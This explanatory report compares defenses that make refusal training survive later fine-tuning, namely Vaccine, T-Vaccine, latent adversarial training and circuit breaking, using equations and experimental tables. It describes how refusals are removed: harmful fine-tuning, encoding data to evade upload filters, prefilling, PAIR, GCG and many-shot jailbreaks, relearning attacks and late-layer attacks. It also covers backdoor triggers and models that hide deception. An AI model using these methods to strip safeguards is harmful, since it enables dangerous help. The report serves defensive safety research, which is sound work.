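# Perturbing activations or perturbing weights: two ways to train safety behavior that survives fine-tuning

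## What safety training has to survive, and the two places to perturb a model

Safety training teaches a language model to decline harmful requests. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new examples, usually to fit it to a particular task. It changes the same numerical weights that safety training set, so even a small amount can remove the refusals. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) was among the first papers to document the problem. According to a policy brief from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, fine-tuning on 10 examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents, broke the guardrails of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which then complied with requests for malware and hate speech. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets also weakened the refusals, but less.

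Researchers have since proposed dozens of defenses. Two families disturb the model during safety training so that later disturbances do less damage. One disturbs the model's internal activations, and the other disturbs its weights.

### How a model comes to refuse

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a vector for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) writes the update at layer $i$ as

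$$h^{i+1} = h^i + F^i(h^i)$$

where $F^i$ is the layer's computation, built from matrices of learned numbers called weights. The vector $h^i$ is the hidden state, or activation: what a layer has computed for a given token so far. (Papers on Vaccine, one of the defenses, call it a hidden embedding.) After the last layer, one more matrix converts the hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. Weights stay the same from one prompt to the next, while the model computes its hidden states afresh for each.

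Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from producing a desired answer. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ made of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, the usual loss is

$$L(w) = -\sum_t \log p_w(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $w$ stands for all the weights. The loss is close to zero when the model gives the whole answer a probability close to one. The gradient, $\nabla L(w)$, collects the derivatives of the loss with respect to every weight. It points in the direction of steepest increase, so training takes a small step the other way, $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla L(w)$, with the learning rate $\eta$ setting the size of the step. Much fine-tuning uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains only a small correction to selected weight matrices, stored as the product of two thin matrices.

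*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways that developers typically train refusals. Supervised fine-tuning applies the loss above to harmful prompts paired with safe answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards the model for responses that people prefer. Most of the defenses in this report build on supervised fine-tuning because it gives them a simple loss to protect.

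A model asked "How do I make a bomb?", a prompt close to an example in *Antibody* (2026), might answer "Sorry, I cannot help you," or it might answer "Sure, here are the steps" and give them. The safety loss is the training loss on the refusal, and the harmful loss is the training loss on the compliant answer. A safe model has a low safety loss and a high harmful loss. The probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt add up to one, so the two losses cannot both be near zero. But both can be high, as in a model that answers every prompt with gibberish, so raising the harmful loss does not by itself preserve refusals.

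Fine-tuning on harmful data raises the safety loss and lowers the harmful loss. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this on Llama2-7B, an open model from Meta, in their survey of the field, *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*. They first trained the model on 1,000 safety examples until the safety loss almost reached zero. Then they fine-tuned it to classify the sentiment of sentences, with varying shares of harmful examples mixed in. The safety loss rose with the harmful share, but accuracy on the sentiment task hardly changed, which makes the damage easy to overlook. In another experiment, training longer on harmful examples lowered the harmful loss, including on harmful examples outside the training set. Training on sentiment data alone slightly raised it.

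These two movements give a defender different targets. A defense can make the safety loss flat around the released weights, so that small weight changes barely raise it. It can instead make the harmful loss flat, so that a step of harmful training gains the attacker little. Or it can make the harmful loss hard to optimize, which may require more curvature rather than less. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) slows an attacker by making the loss more sharply curved, which forces smaller training steps. Papers often call all three defenses robustness.

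### Who does the later fine-tuning

Researchers study two settings. In the first, a company keeps the weights on its own servers and fine-tunes the model on data that customers upload. A share of this data, usually written $p$, is harmful. The customer may be an attacker or may have failed to clean a dataset. Huang and colleagues assume in their survey that the customer controls only the data, while the company chooses the training algorithm and its settings. The company can also inspect uploads, and providers including OpenAI and Google now filter them. Attackers have responded by encoding harmful examples to get past the filter, or by selecting harmless examples that make the model refuse less often.

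OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning platform to new organizations on May 7, 2026, and existing customers will be unable to start new jobs from January 6, 2027, according to its *Deprecations* page. Hosted fine-tuning continues elsewhere, for example through Tinker, a service for customizing open-weight models from the startup Thinking Machines. Tinker's customers supply their own data, loss functions and training loops, according to Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. That gives them more control than the standard threat model allows, although the company can still monitor usage and revoke access.

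The second setting is open-weight release, in which a developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. The attacker now chooses the data, the learning rate and the number of steps, and can try again after a failure. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users can switch off any filter shipped with the model and that the developer cannot recall it. When OpenAI found in April 2025 that an update to GPT-4o had made the model excessively flattering, it restored the previous version. It could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than 3 million times a month.

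Open release rules out most defenses, because someone who has downloaded the weights can simply not run them. Some of these defenses work during fine-tuning, such as SafeInstr, which mixes safety examples into the customer's data and is one of the methods reviewed in *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025). Others repair the model afterwards. An alignment-stage defense instead changes safety training before release, so the attacker receives weights that already include its effect. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of such defenses, therefore treats alignment-stage methods as the only ones that apply to both open release and hosted fine-tuning. Filtering dangerous material out of the original training text also affects the released weights, but it limits what the model knows and does not teach it to refuse. *Targeted Vaccine* (2024) gives companies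 that host fine-tuning another reason to prefer alignment-stage defenses, which is that they require extra computation only once, whereas the alternatives add computation to every customer's job.

### Measuring durability

Qi and colleagues call a safeguard durable if changing the model's weights cannot remove it, or can do so only with significantly more difficulty. One measure of durability is how little the model complies with harmful requests after a stated amount of fine-tuning, provided it keeps its general ability.

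A common measure of harmful compliance is the StrongREJECT score, which rates from 0 to 1 how fully and usefully a model complies with harmful requests. The condition on general ability excludes attacks that wreck the model. Hossain and colleagues count only attacks that lower the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, by at most 10%. Without that limit, the attack that maximized harmfulness on Qwen3-8B cut its accuracy on the test from 59% to 18%. A model that damaged may comply with a dangerous request but give an answer of little use. The defense has to meet the same condition, since otherwise it could make a model safe just by making it incapable.

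The amount of fine-tuning is harder to measure. Researchers often count training steps, and Rosati and colleagues define resistance as the number of steps an attacker needs. But that number depends heavily on the learning rate. They tested a model whose biosecurity knowledge had been suppressed by a defense called TAR. The model started at 29% accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, 510 steps raised its accuracy only to about 31%, while at $10^{-5}$, about 66 steps raised it to 64%. Testing only at the lower learning rate would have made the model look durable.

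How long a model stays safe during an attack also matters. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, object to measuring a model only before and after an attack, because a model that stays safe for 400 steps is more resistant than one that fails at step 50, even if both end in the same state. They instead multiply safety by capability at regular intervals and add up the results over the whole attack. This favors models that keep both at once, but the total doesn't show which one a model lost.

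A durability figure therefore applies only to a stated set of attacks. Qi and colleagues compare it to the rating of a household safe, which may certify that the safe withstands an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. They also distinguish the average user who removes safeguards by accident from the adversary who removes them deliberately. A defense might help with the former and fail against the latter. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic goal against an adversary is to make the attack burdensome. Developers often report that their defenses resist thousands of fine-tuning steps or more, but when other researchers attack the same kinds of models, the best results are around several hundred steps. Even thousands of steps may take an attacker only minutes and cost only tens of dollars.

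The same attack can cause different failures, depending on the safety training. A model with refusal training still has the dangerous knowledge, so the attacker only has to get it to answer harmful requests again. Unlearning tries to suppress the knowledge itself, and fine-tuning that brings it back is called a relearning attack. In unlearning, the safety loss, which the defender wants to keep low, is called the forget loss. StrongREJECT and similar scores test refusal training by rating responses to harmful requests. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), the source of the biology questions above, tests unlearning by measuring accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects.

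A good result on one test does not imply a good result on the other. Thinking Machines fine-tuned its open-weight Inkling models to comply with harmful requests and found that they then gave no more help with weapons or cyberattacks than existing open models do. Fine-tuning had removed the refusals, but the models' dangerous capability was modest to begin with. A model with extensive dangerous knowledge and fragile refusals would be much worse, and a test of refusals alone could not distinguish it from Inkling.

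### Where the perturbation enters

Both families of defense train for the worst case within a limit. Their common template is

$$\min_{w} \; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \rho} \; L_{\text{safe}}(w; \delta)$$

Here $\delta$ is a perturbation, a deliberate change to the model, and the perturbation radius $\rho$ caps its size. The inner maximization finds the perturbation that raises the safety loss most, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights to keep the loss low under that perturbation. Finding the exact worst case is impractical in a large network, so training usually approximates it by following the gradient uphill, then takes an ordinary downhill step on the weights. The perturbation is applied only during training, and developers release the unperturbed weights $w$.

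In the activation family, the disturbance enters between layers:

$$h^{i+1} = h^i + F^i(h^i) + \epsilon^i$$

and $\delta$ is the collection of all the $\epsilon^i$. Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, use this form, with one cap on the combined size of the disturbances across layers. Latent adversarial training (LAT) also searches for harmful changes to hidden states.

Methods in the weight family perturb the weights, so the inner loss becomes $L_{\text{safe}}(w + \delta)$. The standard example is sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), originally a method for improving accuracy on new data. The defenses Booster, Antibody and TAR also perturb the weights, but unlike SAM, they derive the perturbation from the harmful loss. They simulate the update an attacker would make and train the model to limit its effect.

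Fine-tuning is itself a change to the weights, which seems to favor the weight family. An activation perturbation can differ for every prompt and every token, whereas fine-tuning makes one change that all prompts share. The case for perturbing activations is that a weight change can only affect the output by way of the hidden states. If fine-tuning adds $\Delta W$ to a weight matrix $W$, the matrix's output for an input $x$ becomes

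$$(W + \Delta W)x = Wx + \Delta W x$$

so the change appears at that point as a shift of $\Delta W x$. Huang and colleagues built Vaccine on this reasoning: a model that tolerates such shifts should tolerate the weight changes that cause them.

Whether safety training that perturbs activations survives fine-tuning depends on how well the shifts used in training match the ones that fine-tuning produces. Perturbing weights raises a similar doubt, because its guarantee covers, at best, changes smaller than $\rho$, and an attacker can keep training until the weights have moved much farther in a direction chosen to lower the harmful loss. It is still unclear which kind of training better predicts that safe behavior will survive later changes to the weights.

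## Vaccine: keeping hidden embeddings stable during alignment

Vaccine starts from a measurement of how harmful fine-tuning changes a model's hidden states. Huang and colleagues ran the safety prompts through Llama2-7B before and after the same kind of sentiment-task attack as in their survey. They compared the outputs of each attention layer (the component that combines information from different tokens) and found that the L2 norm (length) of the difference grew with the share of harmful examples. They called this shift harmful embedding drift.

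Drift and harmful behavior rose together, but that correlation doesn't establish that drift caused the behavior. Huang and colleagues call the causal link a conjecture in their analysis, although they call drift "the cause" of broken alignment in their list of contributions. The timing in one run gives the causal link some support, since drift began to climb at about step 1,000 of fine-tuning and the safety loss rose after about step 1,500. But any useful change to the weights shifts the hidden states, so drift could be a by-product of whatever removes the refusals. A model with no safety training also drifted, though less.

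Experiments that change hidden states directly give better evidence. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, removed refusals from six open models using 100 harmful examples each. They then ran each damaged model alongside its original and, at every step of the answer, overwrote the damaged model's hidden states at one layer with the original's. Refusals returned when that layer was at or past a certain depth, around layer 15 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, even though the later layers kept their damaged weights. In that attack, altered hidden states in the earlier layers therefore caused the loss of refusals. However, the patch replaced the entire hidden state, so the experiment does not show how large a shift the model could have tolerated while still refusing.

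Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, instead limited drift during the later fine-tuning. They computed a refusal direction, the difference between a model's average hidden state on malicious prompts and on benign ones, and penalized movement along it. Fine-tuning Llama2-7B on harmless data raised the success rate of attacks from 6% to 61% without the penalty, but only to 29% with it. The penalty helped less when the data included 100 attack examples: the success rate was 67% without it and 56% with it.

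Less drift does not always mean a safer model, though. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) compared two ways of using safety examples while fine-tuning Mistral-7B on a series of ordinary tasks. Training on written refusals cut harmful compliance by 51 percentage points relative to the starting model, but made the model refuse many more harmless requests. Training the model to match its original outputs cut harmful compliance by 5 points, even though it rotated the refusal direction less. The effect of a shift in the hidden state depends on its direction as well as its size, and an L2 norm measures only the size.

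### One training step

Vaccine prepares a model for drift by adding artificial shifts to its hidden states during safety training. Let $e_l$ be the hidden state that layer $l$ produces, and let $g_l = \nabla_{e_l} L_{\text{safe}}$ be the gradient of the safety loss with respect to it. If a small shift $\epsilon_l$ enters at each of the $L$ layers, the loss becomes approximately

$$L_{\text{safe}} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} \epsilon_l^{\top} g_l$$

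For a fixed total length $\rho$, this sum is largest when the shifts point along the gradients:

$$\epsilon_l = \rho \, \frac{g_l}{\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{L} \|g_k\|^2}}$$

Layers with larger gradients get larger shifts.

Each training step therefore has two passes. The first runs a batch of safety examples forward and backward through the model to obtain every $g_l$. The second runs the same batch with $\epsilon_l$ added to the output of each layer and computes the gradient of the resulting loss with respect to the weights, which the optimizer uses to update them. Neither pass requires harmful answers as training data.

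The second pass roughly doubles the training time, from 0.37 to 0.73 seconds per step for Llama2-7B. *Vaccine* reports memory use of 38.57 GB, against 38.45 GB for ordinary safety training. But *Antidote* (Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2024), a later paper with the same lead author, reports 56.46 GB against 35.45 GB.

A faster version searches for the shifts only occasionally. Searching once every 100 steps cut the training time almost to that of ordinary training and raised the harmful score, the percentage of unsafe answers, only from 50.4 to 51.0. Searching every 10,000 steps, about twice in a run of the default length, still gave 53.2, compared with 59.2 for ordinary training. If these differences are not noise, most of the benefit does not come from training the model on a new worst-case shift at every step.

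### The original experiments

Huang and colleagues tested Vaccine on Llama2-7B, Vicuna-7B and OPT-2.7B, all small by current standards. For safety training they used 2,000 harmful prompts with safe answers from BeaverTails, a public dataset. The simulated customer then fine-tuned on 1,000 examples at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. They computed the harmful score by having a moderation model classify the answers to 500 unseen malicious prompts. The table gives the results for Llama2-7B on the sentiment task, with $\rho = 2$.

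| Harmful share of data | Harmful score, ordinary alignment | Harmful score, Vaccine | Task accuracy, ordinary alignment | Task accuracy, Vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48.6 | 42.4 | 94.2% | 92.6% |
| 1% | 49.8 | 42.2 | 94.4% | 92.6% |
| 5% | 52.6 | 42.8 | 94.8% | 93.0% |
| 10% | 55.2 | 48.2 | 94.4% | 93.8% |
| 20% | 60.0 | 56.6 | 94.2% | 95.0% |

Vaccine has the lower harmful score in every row, by up to 9.8 points, but 6.2 points of that gap were already there when the data contained nothing harmful. The Vaccine model was also not very safe before any customer fine-tuning, when it scored 43.8. A fairer measure of resistance is how much the score rises when harmful data is added. By this measure, Vaccine resisted small amounts of harmful data better than ordinary alignment did, but was no better against the largest amount. Going from no harmful data to 5% added 0.4 points for Vaccine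 and 4.0 for ordinary alignment, while going from none to 20% added 14.2 and 11.4.

The gap was about 6 points for the other two models. The customer's task mattered more. Vaccine lowered the harmful score from 67.8 to 54.0 when the task was following general instructions, but only from 68.4 to 65.0 when it was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

Raising the radius $\rho$ from 0.01 to 10 made the model safer but less accurate, lowering the harmful score from 54.4 to 44.2 and task accuracy from 94.4% to 89.0%. Random noise worked less well than the gradient. At one noise level, the harmful score was still 56.0 and accuracy fell to 73.8%.

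Raising $\rho$ from 0.01 to 1 reduced the safety loss after the attack from 0.0437 to 0.0075, but the harmful score was 54.4 in both cases. The loss covers examples from safety training, whereas the harmful score covers prompts the model has not seen. Vaccine can thus keep the safety loss nearly flat on its own training data without making the model any safer on new requests.

### Targeted Vaccine

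Vaccine perturbs every layer, which may be too many. In *Targeted Vaccine*, Liu and colleagues perturbed only the first layers of Llama2-7B and varied the number of layers. Perturbing about the first 20 of the 32 layers gave a harmful score of 14.6 after an attack, compared with 23.8 for perturbing all 32. The gradients of the harmful loss were also small in the last ten layers, so the researchers took gradient size as a guide to which layers matter for safety.

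Their method, T-Vaccine, gives each layer the score

$$s_l = \|\nabla_{e_l} L_{\text{harm}}\|$$

computed on a batch from a set of 200 harmful examples, and recomputes the scores every 200 steps. At each training step it draws eight layers at random, with probabilities proportional to their scores. It perturbs the outputs of those eight layers as Vaccine does and updates only their weights. The other layers stay frozen until a later draw selects them. Unlike Vaccine, the method needs some harmful answers, but only to choose the layers.

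T-Vaccine used 23.45 GB of memory on Llama2-7B, which fits on a 24 GB consumer graphics card. In the same tests, Vaccine used 34.25 GB and ordinary alignment used 33.76 GB. Ordinary alignment perturbs nothing but still needs more memory than T-Vaccine, so the saving must come mainly from freezing layers, which avoids storing their gradients and intermediate results.

The next table gives harmful scores for Llama2-7B after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples.

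| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary alignment | Vaccine | T-Vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment task, no harmful data | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Sentiment task, 10% harmful | 30.9 | 23.8 | 15.0 |
| Sentiment task, 40% harmful | 79.2 | 59.9 | 48.3 |
| GSM8K, 10% harmful | 69.7 | 34.3 | 18.0 |

Liu and colleagues used a different version of the safety data, and all three models scored close to 1 when the customer's data was clean. The later differences therefore reflect resistance to the attack rather than different starting scores, which makes this better evidence for Vaccine than the original tests. Both defenses lowered accuracy on the sentiment task. When 10% of the customer's data was harmful, accuracy was 92.0% for Vaccine and 92.4% for T-Vaccine, compared with 95.0% for ordinary alignment. On Qwen2-7B, ordinary alignment already kept the harmful score at 2.6, which left little room for improvement.

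The reason T-Vaccine does better than Vaccine is less clear, because T-Vaccine changes both which layers it perturbs and which it trains. If tolerance to larger shifts were the reason, the harmful score should fall as $\rho$ grows. For $\rho$ from 1 to 6, the scores were 14.8, 16.2, 15.0, 19.8, 10.6 and 16.6, with no visible trend. Some of the gain may come from training fewer layers at a time, and differences of a few points between methods may be noise. Hossain and colleagues later tested T-Vaccine alongside other defenses in TamperBench.

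### Whether a bounded shift can stand in for the attack

*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (Akram, Yenugu and colleagues, 2026), which combines Vaccine with Booster, describes the perturbed neighborhood as "exactly" the one that later harmful fine-tuning would explore. Vaccine depends on this being approximately true.

Fine-tuning acts on a prompt by shifting its hidden states, so the attack fails on that prompt if the shifts, taken together, are no longer than $\rho$ and the original model keeps a low safety loss under every shift up to that length. Vaccine's training addresses the second condition only approximately, because it roughly estimates the worst shift with one gradient step and uses 2,000 training prompts to represent every harmful request that someone might make.

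The first condition depends on the attacker. In *Antidote*, Huang and colleagues found that drift grew with both the learning rate and the number of passes over the data, for Vaccine as for most other defenses. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B on 5,000 examples, 20% of them harmful, with GSM8K as the task:

| Learning rate | Harmful score, ordinary alignment | Harmful score, Vaccine | Task accuracy, Vaccine |
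|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-7}$ | 52.8 | 46.5 | 1.8% |
| $10^{-6}$ | 70.3 | 66.0 | 10.9% |
| $10^{-5}$ | 80.1 | 79.4 | 25.5% |
| $10^{-4}$ | 77.8 | 80.6 | 24.2% |
| $10^{-3}$ | 79.8 | 77.5 | 25.8% |

Vaccine's advantage almost disappeared at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, the lowest at which the model learned the task well. A company that hosts fine-tuning could require a lower rate, but its customers would get a worse model. Someone who has downloaded the weights can use a higher rate.

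Liu and colleagues found that Vaccine halved the harmful score on GSM8K at the same learning rate of $10^{-5}$, so the learning rate alone does not determine how well Vaccine works. Their attack used about 100 harmful examples, while the attack in *Antidote* used about 1,000. The safety data and the size of the LoRA adapters also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the amount of harmful data. The results are still consistent with Vaccine working until the attack pushes the hidden states too far.

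Training with a larger $\rho$ does not solve this, because an attacker can always train for longer. It also lowers accuracy and makes the safety training harder. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a badly chosen radius can make training unstable or the defense ineffective. Researchers have mostly kept the original value of $\rho = 2$, which *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) still uses for its Vaccine baseline.

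The direction of the shift matters as well as its length. Vaccine's shifts raise the safety loss as fast as possible, which could mean pushing the model toward gibberish, while an attacker tries to lower the harmful loss. Huang and colleagues' survey distinguishes forgetting refusals from "revitalization" of harmful knowledge. Vaccine addresses the forgetting, but because it never computes the harmful loss, it has no direct way to slow the attacker's progress once the shift exceeds $\rho$.

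An attacker can also choose which layers to change. Lee and colleagues froze layers 0 to 17 of Llama-3.1-8B and repeated their attack on the layers above. Hidden states up to layer 17 stayed identical to the original model's, so there was no drift at the depth where patching had earlier restored refusals. The refusal rate still fell from above 90% to at most 1%, and the depth at which patching worked moved to layer 27 or 28. Vaccine perturbs those late layers during training, but T-Vaccine seldom selects them because their harmful gradients are small. An attack confined to the last layers should therefore be especially effective against T-Vaccine. This is a prediction, since Lee and colleagues attacked models that had neither defense.

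## Latent adversarial training: searching for the hidden states that cause harm

Vaccine perturbs hidden states to imitate the drift that fine-tuning causes. Latent adversarial training (LAT) also perturbs hidden states, but researchers developed it because a model may misbehave on prompts that its developers never thought to test. Ordinary adversarial training searches for prompts that make the model fail and trains the model on them, so it can fix only the kinds of failure that the search finds.

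### Why search hidden states instead of prompts

Jermyn (2022), in *Latent Adversarial Training*, describes a model that behaves well unless its prompt contains the solution to a hard cryptographic problem. Developers could not find that trigger by searching over prompts, because they would have to solve the problem first. But some hidden state must encode that the solution is valid, and altering that state would set off the bad behavior without the trigger. Jermyn therefore proposes training the model to behave well while an adversary, the Surgeon, changes its hidden states to raise its loss.

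The Surgeon needs limits, because at the last layer it could force the model to output any forbidden word, and training against that would achieve nothing. Jermyn suggested keeping it out of the last few layers, capping the size of its changes and letting it alter perhaps 10% of the activations in a layer. The method also requires hidden states with some structure that the Surgeon can exploit. A model that had already learned to deceive its developers might scramble its computations so that no simple change exposed the deception, so Jermyn advised using LAT before deception could develop.

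Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*. They argue that hidden states represent concepts more compactly than text does, so a failure that is hard to trigger with a prompt may be easier to trigger by changing the hidden states. The search is also simpler, because gradients can directly adjust a vector of numbers but not discrete tokens.

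This search reaches some hidden states that no real prompt could produce but that fine-tuning might. This is a reason to hope that LAT also makes safety training more durable. However, Casper and colleagues designed it to handle unexpected inputs, not attackers with access to the model's internals.

In their tests on an image classifier, a text classifier and Llama-2-7B, LAT usually gave a better balance of accuracy and robustness than adversarial training on inputs or embeddings. But in some configurations, LAT made a language model respond more strongly to a trojan, a hidden trigger that the researchers had planted.

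### Untargeted and targeted LAT

Casper and colleagues used untargeted LAT, in which the adversary only tries to make the good answer less likely. Let $y^+$ be a refusal, $y^-$ a harmful answer, and $p_w(y \mid x, \delta)$ the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ when $\delta$ shifts its hidden states. The objective is

$$\min_w \; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \rho} \; -\log p_w(y^+ \mid x, \delta)$$

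Vaccine has the same form and uses a single gradient step for the inner search. Here too, the adversary can succeed by pushing the model toward gibberish.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, introduced a targeted version for language models, in which the adversary steers toward a specific harmful answer. For refusal training, the adversary solves

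$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta\| \le \rho} \; \bigl[-\log p_w(y^- \mid x, \delta) - \log\bigl(1 - p_w(y^+ \mid x, \delta)\bigr)\bigr]$$

and the model then trains against the shift it found:

$$\min_w \; \bigl[-\log p_w(y^+ \mid x, \delta^*) - \log\bigl(1 - p_w(y^- \mid x, \delta^*)\bigr) + L_{\text{benign}}(w)\bigr]$$

The adversary's first term makes the harmful answer more likely, and its second makes the refusal less likely. The model's first two terms do the reverse. $L_{\text{benign}}$, which the model computes without the adversary, preserves ordinary ability either by training on harmless conversations or by penalizing departures from the original model's predictions.

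Targeted LAT trains for a low safety loss and a high harmful loss throughout a ball of hidden states. It does not make the harmful loss flat or hard to optimize with respect to the weights. The term that discourages harmful answers is close to zero once the perturbed model is unlikely to give them, so training then does little to push the harmful loss higher.

Each training step begins with the inner loop, which keeps the weights fixed. The adversary moves $\delta$ a short distance down the gradient of its own loss. If $\delta$ is now longer than $\rho$, the adversary shrinks it back to that length. It then repeats these steps, a procedure called projected gradient descent. The outer update then holds the resulting $\delta^*$ fixed and changes the weights once.

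For their jailbreak experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues attacked layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, capping the L2 norm of the perturbation separately at each layer. They perturbed activations only at the prompt tokens, because the adversary and the model train on different answers. They found LAT hard to tune, and its results depended on the dataset, the layers and the size of the cap. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026), which describes a variant that needs less compute, recommends keeping the defense's interventions out of very late layers, much as Jermyn suggested for the Surgeon.

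### Jailbreaks and backdoors

Jailbreaks are inputs designed to get around a model's refusals. Sheshadri and colleagues tested several kinds on Llama-3-8B. Prefilling writes the start of a compliant answer for the model to continue. PAIR uses a second model to rewrite the request until it works, and GCG appends a string of tokens chosen using gradients. The many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of compliance and adds a GCG string. The table gives the success rate of each attack.

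| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 0.488 | 0.135 | 0.068 |
| PAIR | 0.089 | 0.143 | 0.033 |
| GCG | 0.197 | 0.039 | 0.009 |
| Many-shot | 0.165 | 0.033 | 0.000 |

The defended model almost never refused harmless requests, although its score on the knowledge test MMLU fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. The last column also includes adversarial training on the token embeddings, so not all of the improvement is due to LAT. On Llama-2-7B, where the researchers tested embedding perturbations separately, those alone cut every attack's success rate to 0.043 or less. Untargeted LAT did much worse than targeted LAT against prefilling and GCG.

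The backdoor experiment comes closer to Jermyn's example. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models that gave harmful answers whenever a secret phrase appeared in the prompt, and tried to remove this behavior without knowing the phrase. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer over another, with and without LAT. A separate reward model scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores. When the prompt contained the phrase "SpyL4bb," the average score was −6.95 for the original model, −1.27 after DPO and 2.78 after DPO with LAT. LAT raised the score for all five phrases, although for one of them it only reached about zero. The researchers knew roughly what kind of harm to look for, whereas the earlier trojan experiments used an untargeted adversary without this information.

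### Retraining a model on what it has unlearned

Unlike the first two experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues' third, on unlearning, changed the weights after the defense was in place. They suppressed knowledge of hazardous biology and cybersecurity in Zephyr-7B using two methods, each with and without LAT. Gradient ascent lowers the probability of the text to be forgotten. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) trains the hidden states for that text to match a random vector, while keeping those for other text unchanged. For both methods, the LAT adversary searched for shifts that made the forgotten text likely again.

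In the relearning attack, the researchers trained the model for up to 20 iterations on only two examples, drawn at random from the material it was supposed to forget. They tested the model on WMDP after 5, 10 and 20 iterations, kept the highest score, and averaged over three runs. The attack closed 74.7% of the gap between the unlearned model and the original without LAT, and 59.9% with it.

Those percentages make LAT look better at resisting relearning than the underlying scores do:

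| Unlearning method and subject | Original model | After unlearning | After relearning | Points regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, biology | 62.5% | 37.4% | 63.0% | 25.6 |
| Gradient ascent with LAT, biology | 62.5% | 26.9% | 55.4% | 28.5 |
| RMU, cybersecurity | 43.2% | 28.4% | 35.0% | 6.6 |
| RMU with LAT, cybersecurity | 43.2% | 24.4% | 31.0% | 6.6 |

In these cases, the models with LAT regained at least as many points as the models without it. They finished lower because they had started lower. Starting lower also gave them a larger gap to close, so they closed a smaller percentage of it. LAT had suppressed the knowledge more thoroughly before the attack, but it did not clearly slow relearning. Results also varied a good deal between runs. For RMU on biology, accuracy after relearning was 50.3% without LAT (standard error 5.8 points) and 43.0% with it (standard error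 7.4 points).

A later test found no advantage from adding LAT to RMU. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), three of whom also worked on the earlier paper, removed hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and then tried to recover it with six attacks on hidden states or weights. Their fine-tuning attacks used at most 128 examples and 16 steps. RMU alone lowered accuracy from 70% to 26%, and the best of the six attacks raised it to 57%. With LAT, accuracy was 32% before the attacks and 64% after the best one. The test used a different model, so it does not refute the earlier result, but a benefit that disappears on another model is a weak basis for releasing a model's weights.

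### Circuit breaking and the 10,000-step test

Both relearning tests were short. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) found that continued fine-tuning made the model more harmful in all 72 runs with Vaccine and five other defenses, but it did not test LAT. The longest test of LAT is in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which compared LAT with removing dangerous material from the pretraining data.

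They combined LAT with circuit breaking, which had achieved the best balance of unlearning and general ability in the tests by Che and colleagues. Circuit breaking, also called representation rerouting, uses one set of text that the model should still handle normally and another that it should not. It trains LoRA adapters to keep the hidden states for the first set unchanged and to make those for the second set orthogonal (at right angles) to the original ones. This is meant to scramble the model's processing of harmful material so that later layers can no longer use it.

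O'Brien and colleagues added LAT with an adversary that attacked six layers, from layer 5 to layer 30, and took four optimization steps for every training step. They describe the combination as similar to TAR, except that the adversary acts on hidden states rather than weights.

For the comparison, the researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. One was trained on all the data. For the others, they removed documents likely to contain knowledge relevant to biological weapons. They applied circuit breaking, with and without LAT, to the model trained on unfiltered data. They then fine-tuned all the models on hazardous biology papers for two passes, a total of 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps. They ran each attack four times, twice on all the weights and twice with LoRA. Each attack took about 17 hours on two H200 graphics processors.

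Before any tampering, circuit breaking and filtering were about equally effective. Circuit breaking did slightly better on multiple-choice questions, and filtering did slightly better when the model had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. Filtering held up better under fine-tuning, which the filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps. O'Brien and colleagues report that this is more than ten times the resistance of existing post-training defenses. LAT added little to circuit breaking overall, although it helped against some prompt-only attacks.

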